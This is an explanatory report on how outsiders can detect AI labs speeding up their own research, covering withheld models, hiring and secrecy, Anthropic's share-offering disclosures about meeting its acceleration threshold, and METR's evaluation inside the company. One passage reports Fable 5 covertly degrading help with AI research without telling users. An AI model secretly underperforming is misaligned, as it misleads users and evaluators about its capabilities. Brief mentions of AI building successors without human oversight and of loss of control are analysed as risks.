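Legal liability helps a little, because a company that lies to investors risks lawsuits and prosecution. But executives can say they "expect" AI to transform their research without giving a number that anyone could later prove wrong. Customers have a better test than investors, since they can use the product every day and stop paying if it disappoints.

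## Selling products and recruiting staff

Customers soon learn what the model a lab sells can do, but they learn little about the model its own staff are using. The lab also has to recruit researchers, who know what the internal model can do and often leave for competitors.

### What a product tells outsiders

When a lab releases a model, outsiders learn its benchmark scores and price, and soon get some evidence of how much people use it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). *Behold Mythos!* (2026), in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, noted that the company didn't disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods. Sales are harder to fake than benchmark scores. In the spring of 2026, Axios reported that more than 1,000 companies were each spending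 over $1 million a year on Claude, twice as many as two months earlier.

Selling models also lets outsiders estimate how fast they are improving, by plotting the released versions over time. Kwon and Casper point out that customers want stable versions, while a lab can change an internal system continuously. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks released models with an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. But Epoch can score only models it has access to. If a lab's internal model is three months ahead of its product, the open models are about seven months behind that lab.

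Figures published by Anthropic show that products can badly mislead people about the pace of progress. Anthropic calculated its own version of Epoch's index, on which its models gained about 15 or 16 points a year until early 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7 without putting it on general sale, scored far above that trend line. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 4.3, depending on which earlier model is used as the starting point. Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, and its score was back on the old line, so an outsider who had seen only the products would have thought nothing had changed.

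Scores such as the one for Mythos were evidence of the pace of progress, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell from them what had caused the jump or whether AI was responsible. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited human research but withheld the details because they were sensitive. A larger training run may also have contributed.

People who follow a lab's products can also miss a slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on November 30 that Dario Amodei had announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Customers would have noticed nothing that day, because the models on sale were the same.

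### How long labs keep models to themselves

Labs were holding models back before chatbots were widely known. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, just before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

OpenAI revealed a stronger internal model on July 19, 2025, when its researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Three former medalists graded the proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In his thread, which the programmer Simon Willison copied onto a blog, Wei said OpenAI would release nothing this good at mathematics for several months. Two days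 later Google announced the same score for a version of its Gemini Deep Think model. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the contest's organizers had certified Google's result but not OpenAI's.

The models on sale did much worse. Gizmodo reported that when researchers gave the same problems to public models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, none scored above 13, and a bronze medal required 19. The 22-point gap exaggerates the difference between the underlying models. Within days, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by making it repeatedly check and correct its own proofs. In November DeepSeek published the weights of a model with gold-medal results, so any lead OpenAI had over the public in this kind of mathematics was gone about four months after Wei's announcement.

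Neither company simply put its winning model on sale. In August Google offered subscribers a faster Deep Think that it rated at bronze level, and gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek later said a better version of its model would come out within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* quotes him as saying public releases now have high requirements. Ordinary product work evidently caused part of the delay.

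OpenAI could have kept the result secret. It had not entered the contest and had no customers for the model, and the team that started the project had only three people, according to Scientific American. OpenAI seems most likely to have announced the result for prestige, including among the researchers both companies wanted to hire.

The dates are clearer for Mythos. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24, 2026, and released a risk report the same day that apparently didn't mention the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long technical account of Mythos Preview, followed on April 7, and a little over 40 organizations got access to fix flaws in their software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the public got Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5 was a newer model of the same class, released with extra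 safeguards.

| Model | In use or working at the lab | Public learned of it | Public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | by July 2025 | July 19, 2025 | not in that form |
| Claude Mythos class | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 |

Anthropic thus kept the capability secret for six weeks and kept the public from using anything comparable for 15 weeks. Three days after the release, the US government used export controls to force the company to withdraw Fable 5. It returned on July 1, 18 weeks after the first internal use.

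Amodei gave the dates as February and June in a post on X on October 21, 2026, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed the delay among nine safety decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially. He said the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against hacking and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The headline gives the delay as four months, but by the system card's dates it was closer to three and a half.

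Anthropic gave up its lead in the market, but its own staff could use Mythos throughout, and for those weeks competitors could not buy it to speed up their research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from AI Futures Project, argues on these grounds that a lab should not delay release unless it also slows down development and internal use, because the delay otherwise widens the gap between what the lab has and what everyone else knows about. The note concedes that early release could help people build weapons or break into computers, and that it would let rivals speed up their research too. It still concludes, tentatively, that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

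Amodei's explanation is plausible because Anthropic disclosed the model's hacking ability and gave the model to people who could use it for defense. But a lab that wanted a private research advantage could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two kinds of delay apart.

The wait was about seven months for GPT-4 and about half that for Mythos, so these cases don't show it getting longer. But once research speeds up, a wait of the same length hides more progress.

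### What researchers expected labs to do

In 2025, Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly answered, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company. Claude, an AI model, sorted the answers into these groups from the transcripts, so the groups are only roughly separated. The study also reports that 17 of 25 held a looser expectation, that labs and governments would keep more to themselves.

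Besides competition and the shortage of chips, people in six interviews gave security as a reason for secrecy. These concerns included distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. One PhD student thought a lab would avoid this by never selling its best model and distilling it into cheaper products itself.

People also expected release for reasons other than investor pressure. In four interviews, people argued that a lab knows little about most industries and would earn more by letting customers find uses for its models. In three, they doubted that any lab could keep a lead for long, since staff change jobs, spies steal, and other labs make the same discoveries. In seven, people said the government might not let a company keep such a model to itself, and one researcher imagined the FBI raiding the lab. But when the US government stepped in over Fable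 5, it stopped the public from using the model.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold Fable 5 but covertly limited its usefulness for AI research. Researchers called this secret sabotage, and Anthropic backed down a day after the release. Fable 5 now tells users when it refuses requests related to building highly capable AI or passes them to a weaker model.

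This restriction matters a great deal to anyone trying to detect acceleration, because they most need to measure skill at AI research. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on such work under the original policy would have unknowingly measured the limits Anthropic had set, whereas an outsider testing it under the new policy at least knows that the test has failed.

### When chips are worth more inside the lab

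A large data center usually takes a year or more to build, so a lab can't quickly get more chips and has to divide the ones it has between customers and research. A former researcher at a leading lab, interviewed by Field and colleagues, guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

For a rough comparison, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026. At the interviewee's rate of $10 per dollar, a chip would have been worth more doing research than serving customers.

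The guess is only one person's, and the return would probably fall as a lab added more AI researchers, because the best ideas would be tried first. Revenue also arrives soon, in cash that can pay for the next data center. A lab short of money would therefore tend to sell products, while one with Anthropic's reserves can afford to wait for returns from research.

Automating research would make the shortage worse, because AI systems doing research need chips to run as well as chips for their experiments. But a lab could keep selling its products and free up chips by raising prices, tightening usage limits, or steering customers toward smaller models. Outsiders would see these changes, but labs also make them when a product is popular, so customers would complain about the limits without learning how the lab was using its other chips.

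### Los Alamos and a lab in San Francisco

The Army controlled the people who designed the atomic bomb far more tightly than any AI company controls its staff. Los Alamos, which opened in 1943, stood on a remote mesa in New Mexico behind fences and guards. All personal mail went through one post office box in Santa Fe, and censors read it. Residents could not tell their relatives where they lived or what they worked on.

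General Groves wanted to limit each scientist to the information their own work required, even inside Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that they could not solve the problem without discussing it, and he held a weekly meeting where scientific staff heard about the whole project. So the people who designed the bomb knew far more about it than the people who enriched the uranium, and the Army relied on the laboratory's isolation to keep that knowledge from getting out.

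University scientists came to Los Alamos because they feared a German bomb and because many of the best physicists in the world were already there. Pay had little to do with recruitment, since they generally earned about what their old jobs had paid. Joseph Rotblat left for reasons of conscience late in 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb program. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving. The actual spies, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, continued to work at the laboratory.

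An AI researcher in San Francisco can resign and immediately join a competitor, because California law voids most agreements not to compete. Trade secret law forbids taking documents, but it doesn't stop people from using their general skill and experience. Britain restricts such moves more. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff there had non-compete terms of up to a year, during which they would be paid not to work.

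Companies have tried to stop former staff from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to cancel their shares if they criticized it. OpenAI dropped those terms after the news site Vox published them. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but New York's similar RAISE Act does not, according to Kwon and Casper.

Employees who own shares have their own reason to keep quiet. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. An employee holding several years of such stock could lose a lot of money if a leak helped a competitor or brought in regulators.

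Once a company is listed, as Anthropic now is, its shares also make acceleration harder to hide. US law generally forbids insiders from trading on important undisclosed information. If acceleration were important enough to move the share price, the people who knew about it could not lawfully sell. The company would probably have to bar them from trading while the secret lasted, and employees who needed to sell shares to pay mortgages or tax bills would want to know why. A company could reduce this problem by telling very few people, or by keeping everyone to fixed selling plans set up beforehand.

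### The price of not publishing

Scientists like to publish because it brings credit and makes it easier to get another job, so a company that forbids publishing may have to pay them more. The economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much more in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004).

Stern asked biologists finishing their postdoctoral research about all the job offers they had received, including those they turned down. Among offers made to the same person, those that allowed more scientific freedom, including freedom to publish, paid about a quarter less. He compared offers within each person because the strongest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, and the discount did not show up without that comparison. Employers that let scientists publish also have a reason to pay more, since those scientists hear about other people's discoveries sooner and may be worth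 more to the company.

Biologists of that period may not resemble today's AI researchers, and a later survey of doctoral students by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found that some would give up publishing without extra pay. But Stern's figure allows a rough calculation. If openness lowers pay by a quarter, a secretive lab would have to pay a third more than an open one. For 1,000 researchers who would otherwise earn $1.5 million each, the extra pay would total $500 million a year, well under 1% of what Anthropic owes for computing in the year from October 2026.

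Labs have been willing to pay very large sums for researchers. In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up by hiring researchers from its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim Meta called misleading. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, who was 24, accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information that recruits wanted to manage few people and have as many chips as possible. An academic who wants to train large models has almost no options outside these labs.

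Meanwhile the companies became less open. Axios reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. If openness had been essential for hiring, the leading labs could hardly have let it fall so far while spending so much to compete for staff.

Safe Superintelligence is more secretive than the other labs. According to The Wall Street Journal, it asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container and discouraged staff from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles. It still recruited well-known researchers, although one of its founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

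Some researchers care about more than pay. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff two years after hiring them, compared with 64% at Meta. Tworek, who had promised the better olympiad model, left OpenAI in January 2026 to explore research that he said was hard to do there. A month earlier, WIRED had reported that economists at OpenAI had quit because they thought the company was reluctant to publish unwelcome findings. This suggests that a very secretive lab would lose some good people. AI Frontiers argues that cutting networks off from the internet for security would also slow the work and deter recruits used to Silicon Valley's open habits.

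Labs still publish to attract recruits, but they can choose what to publish. Safety research and impressive results appeal to applicants without revealing how the lab trains its models or how much of its work AI now does. Wei's olympiad thread gave the score and named and thanked colleagues, but it did not explain the method.

### What people carry out with them

Staff sometimes reveal a capability long before the company does. In November 2023, Reuters and The Information reported that OpenAI had a project called Q\*, which some researchers thought was a breakthrough in reasoning. Reuters described it again the next summer, under the name Strawberry. OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, in September 2024, ten months after the first reports. The reports were vague, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell then whether the researchers were right.

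Accidents also reveal information about labs' models. A draft announcement of Mythos leaked before Anthropic was ready to publish it. According to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's language models in July 2025. Someone who found the models could have learned that they existed and perhaps what they could do, but not how quickly xAI was improving them.

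Employees sometimes keep a company's secrets. Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages and read discussions about the design of its models. Executives told the staff at a company meeting that April, but hundreds of people kept the breach out of the press until The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

People who change jobs probably reveal more about a lab's pace than leakers do. Meta's recruits in 2025 included several contributors to o1, and it made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its new laboratory. Even without taking any files, such researchers know how long experiments took at their old company and how much of the code AI was writing. A new employer can ask them general questions and compare their answers with what other recruits remember. Their knowledge goes out of date within months, but new recruits keep arriving.

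Competitors learn about acceleration this way, but the public and regulators do not. This also limits how long one American lab could secretly stay far ahead of the others, at least while people do the research.

### When AI does the research

Both kinds of exposure from staff depend on how many people know. Suppose everyone who knows a secret has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance that the secret stays hidden for six months is less than 1%. With 100 people it is about 60%, and with 10 it is 95%. The OpenAI break-in suggests that the risk per person can be lower than 1%. Even at 1%, a lab that needed only ten people to direct its research could reasonably expect to keep a secret for six months.

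At the same time, recruitment would no longer give labs a reason to publish, because a lab that needs only a few dozen people to manage its AI researchers can pay them whatever they ask. Competitors would also find fewer knowledgeable people to hire, so knowledge would spread more slowly between labs just as the gap between them might be growing fastest.

Replacing researchers with AI could be hard to hide while it was happening. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies would not need so many researchers once AI could improve itself. Researchers who lost their work to an AI system would know roughly what it could do, and they would have less reason to protect the company, though they would still own shares in it. Outsiders could also notice if a lab stopped advertising research jobs. A careful company might keep everyone on the payroll, since salaries would be small compared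 with its computing bill, and move most of them to projects away from the main effort.

Sales would remain a more reliable source of information, because a lab that needs revenue has to keep offering products people will pay for, and competition would make it hard to sell an old model for long. But a lab only has to stay slightly ahead of what its rivals sell. If its research were moving much faster than theirs, it could do that with models its own staff had stopped using.

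## What Anthropic's share offering disclosed about acceleration

Between October 26 and November 10, 2026, Anthropic published three versions of a warning to investors about AI speeding up its own research. In the first, it warned that it might notice an acceleration only after the fact. In the third, it disclosed that it had met the acceleration threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI helps produce two years of progress in one year. The company seems not to have announced this anywhere else first, and nobody could have worked it out from its products or accounts.

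### How a public offering forces disclosure

The prospectus is the main part of the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before a public offering. It must describe the business, its finances and the main risks of buying the shares. SEC staff review it and can ask for changes, but the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on its accuracy and that telling investors otherwise is a crime.

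The review can begin in private. On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The announcement included little else, because the SEC rule that permits such announcements allows only basic facts. The SEC's staff could read the draft for almost five months before the public could. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a company must publish its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where executives pitch the shares. Anthropic published on October 26, so its road show could start on November 10 at the earliest.

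Until October, outsiders had to rely mostly on other companies for official documents about Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found 999 SEC filings from January 1 to July 17 that named Anthropic. These filings helped outsiders estimate its computing costs, but not the speed of its research.

A company can amend its prospectus until the SEC declares the registration effective, which the SEC did for Anthropic on November 18. Rijo notes that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and that Anthropic's updated the accounts. The accounts in the October version stopped at the end of June, and some commentators accused the company of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare the third-quarter figures, which appeared a week later.

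The effective date matters because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Once they show the error, the company has almost no defense, but its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Each of Anthropic's 22 underwriters therefore had a reason to question doubtful statements.

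On November 20 Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. This was about $12 billion more than the total reported on the first day of trading, because the underwriters used an option to buy extra shares. If a hidden fact came out and pushed the price 10% below $83, buyers could claim more than $9 billion. Buyers can claim nothing while the shares trade above $83, because Section 11 measures losses from the offering price.

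A private company has a narrower duty. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids lies and misleading half-truths in any sale of shares, public or private, but investors who sue under it must show that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company that stored heavy fuel oil and had not told investors about a coming international rule that would reduce demand for the oil. The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence violates the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue only if it makes something the company did say misleading, even when another regulation requires the disclosure. The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which penalizes a company for leaving out required facts.

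When Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May, securities law did not generally require it to volunteer that AI was speeding up its research. The public offering changed that only indirectly, because no SEC form requires a company to report how fast its research is moving. A company must disclose the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, and the company and its lawyers decide whether acceleration is one of them.

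### Warnings about things that have already happened

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus, which is 338 pages long according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Six of the nine safety items concerned AI itself, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

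Companies often write risk factors as things that "may" happen, but courts have objected when the event had already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw and told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let shareholders sue, reasoning that a warning about what might go wrong can mislead people if it has already gone wrong. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

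Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 the same court let a lawsuit over this warning proceed as well, even though the misuse had not yet visibly hurt Facebook's business when the report came out. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

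Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings apply. The Sixth Circuit is less strict. In a 2015 case about the owner of KFC, it said that investors should not expect to learn from a warning about future risks which ones are already happening. The Alphabet and Facebook shareholders, who sued under Rule 10b-5, also had to allege intent. Anthropic's shareholders would not have to under Section 11, so saying that something "may" happen when it already has is more dangerous for a company in a prospectus than in a quarterly report.

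### Three versions of one paragraph

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the paragraph on acceleration in the three filings. In October, Anthropic wrote that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterward. A lawyer who had read the Alphabet and Facebook rulings would make this kind of correction.

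In the November 2 version, Anthropic added that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as having done so. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic also said it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a change to its policy to keep humans in control.

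Eight days later, Anthropic had removed the sentence about current models. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

| Filing | Noticing an acceleration too late | The acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | might happen | no warning that it was close |
| November 2 | had already happened | might be met "imminently" |
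| November 10 | had already happened | met, because of expected progress |

Anthropic's research is unlikely to have changed much in eight days, so the company had presumably reached a conclusion about evidence it mostly had already. It may have been prompted partly by an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR estimated on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

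The final wording protects the company against two accusations. Buyers could have accused Anthropic of hiding a risk if it had wrongly denied meeting the threshold, or of overselling its research if it had claimed too much. Congress has shielded many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors when the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic gave the basis for its opinion in the same sentence and added that it was still assessing the data.

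The determination also seemed to conflict with the system card for Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the company's policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen.

### What the threshold measures

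The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at up to five times a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this.

In November the company relied on the other, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". All of the following must hold:

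- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing or a general rise in productivity.
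- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines double the rate as two baseline years of progress in a single year. Because yearly gains multiply, this requires more than doubling a normal year's gain. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and makes training methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two normal years bring a gain of 81 times, so one year at double the rate must also bring a gain of 81 times.

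Now suppose that AI does not increase the supply of chips, so computing still grows only threefold in a year. To double the overall rate of progress, efficiency would then have to improve 27-fold that year, which would normally take three years of work on training methods. AI would therefore have to triple the speed of that work. Researchers might have to become much more than three times as productive, since they would still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

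The policy is voluntary, but it links the threshold to plans for ambitious security research, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, and a system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from people or AI systems. Anthropic also promised to publish risk reports on this work and have at least one outside expert review them.

Another of Anthropic's promises could cost shareholders money. If the company has built or will soon build a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it says it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A reasonable investor would want to know how close the company was to that point. The timing of the training delay that Dario Amodei announced on November 30 suggests the threshold may have been the reason, but doesn't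 prove it.

### Code, hours and revenue

For months, Anthropic had been publishing figures on its own use of AI. In June, days after the confidential filing, it released the essay *When AI builds itself*, which included internal data. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Executives had put the share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

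The typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the comparison period as 2021–2025, which can't be quite right, because output stayed flat through 2024 and then began to climb. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. An engineer with an AI assistant might also write code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, and some of it would presumably never have been done without Claude.

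In a March poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because other research had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

The most striking number comes from a test in which Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the possible gain depends on how slow the program is at the start, and Anthropic warned readers not to treat these results as a real speedup in training.

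Claude did less well at deciding what to try next, which may matter more for the pace of research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked the models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude evidently helps catch mistakes, but a lab that let it make every such decision would probably do worse.

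On October 16, ten days before the public filing, Anthropic published another study of itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. One person can run several agents at once, and an hour of agent work isn't necessarily equivalent to an hour of human work. The study also found that people had become the bottleneck. Even employees outside technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

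According to Huxiu, the prospectus reported that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. The nearly fivefold increase mostly shows how fast customers were buying, though it looks like a measure of productivity. It would have been much the same if AI had contributed nothing to research.

An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. They measure how much work people and machines do, while the threshold depends on how fast the models improve and how fast they would have improved without AI. Anthropic also relied on forecasts for the November determination. As Zinner points out, it did not disclose in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

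### Why Anthropic disclosed it then

Investor law is the best explanation for the timing. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had promised only to publish more "soon" about trends in acceleration. Its policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and the previous one had come out in August, so Anthropic could have waited until February 2027. The policy also sets a 30-day deadline when Anthropic decides that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analyzed, but the November determination was about future models. The share offering had a much closer deadline, because the registration took effect eight days after the second amendment, and from then on Anthropic could be liable for anything material it had left out.

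The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic may soon show why the paragraph changed. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing such letters, which in this case means until December 17. The letters should show whether the SEC's staff asked about the paragraph. If the staff did not, Anthropic and its lawyers probably made the changes on their own initiative.

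But the law could not have produced this disclosure without the voluntary policy. Anthropic had something definite to admit because it had defined a threshold in advance and assigned people to check whether it had been reached. A lab with no such policy could write that AI "may increasingly contribute" to its research, and a shareholder would struggle to prove that false or misleading. Securities law may therefore give labs a small reason to keep their safety thresholds vague.

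The policy had also led Anthropic to disclose a good deal before the offering became public. In its August risk report, the company estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Readers of that report learned from the November filing that the company's view had changed.

State law seems to have had little influence on the disclosure. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, far less than a company could owe under Section 11. The summaries SB 53 requires are confidential. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

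Marketing is a more serious rival explanation. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepts that would see acceleration as very good news. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are. Anthropic had also discussed early signs of acceleration in May, before it submitted even a confidential draft (Axios), so the SEC did not have to make it raise the subject.

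But Anthropic put the news in a long list of warnings and issued no press release, which a company that wanted to advertise a doubling of its research pace would probably not do. Anthropic may have had a legal reason for that too, since the law restricts how a company can promote its shares outside the prospectus during an offering. The best guess is that Anthropic was happy for investors to know its research was accelerating, and that the offering made it say so earlier and more precisely than it would have chosen.

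Section 11 gives a lab much less reason to disclose acceleration that it regards purely as good news, because the section compensates people who paid too much for their shares. Suppose a lab conceals that its research pace has doubled, sells shares at $83, and sees them rise to $150 when the truth comes out. The buyers have made money and have nothing to claim. People who sold before the news could complain that they sold too cheaply, but after *Macquarie* they would generally need to show that the company misled them, not merely that it kept quiet. Acceleration belonged in Anthropic's prospectus as a risk because it could lead to delays, new regulation or a loss of control. Anthropic warned, for example, that people might no longer be able to see some of its processes and might find them hard to understand or control.

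### Anthropic after the listing, and OpenAI before it

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19. The company must now publish regular reports, starting with its annual report for 2026, which is due by the end of March. Shareholders who think those reports are misleading will usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, so saying nothing about acceleration will carry less legal risk for Anthropic than it did during the offering. Silence will still be awkward, because the company has told investors that it met the threshold and that further reports will follow.

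SpaceX, which also builds AI models, listed before Anthropic this year and raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News. OpenAI had also submitted a confidential draft registration statement by June, but in late October Parekh reported that its listing was now expected in 2027. Until OpenAI publishes the statement, it can share its view of acceleration with a few investors and decide how much to tell the public, provided it misleads nobody. When it publishes, it will also have to release its earlier drafts, and outsiders will be able to see what it told the SEC about its research while those drafts were confidential.

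## What an outside evaluator found at Anthropic and what was redacted

The evaluator METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's research had roughly doubled, based on internal data that Anthropic let it examine. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met the acceleration threshold, but did not say how fast its research was moving.

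### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading labs (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews.

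METR saw training metrics, headcount, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its results depend on Anthropic's records being accurate.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through the evaluation, it dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that split.

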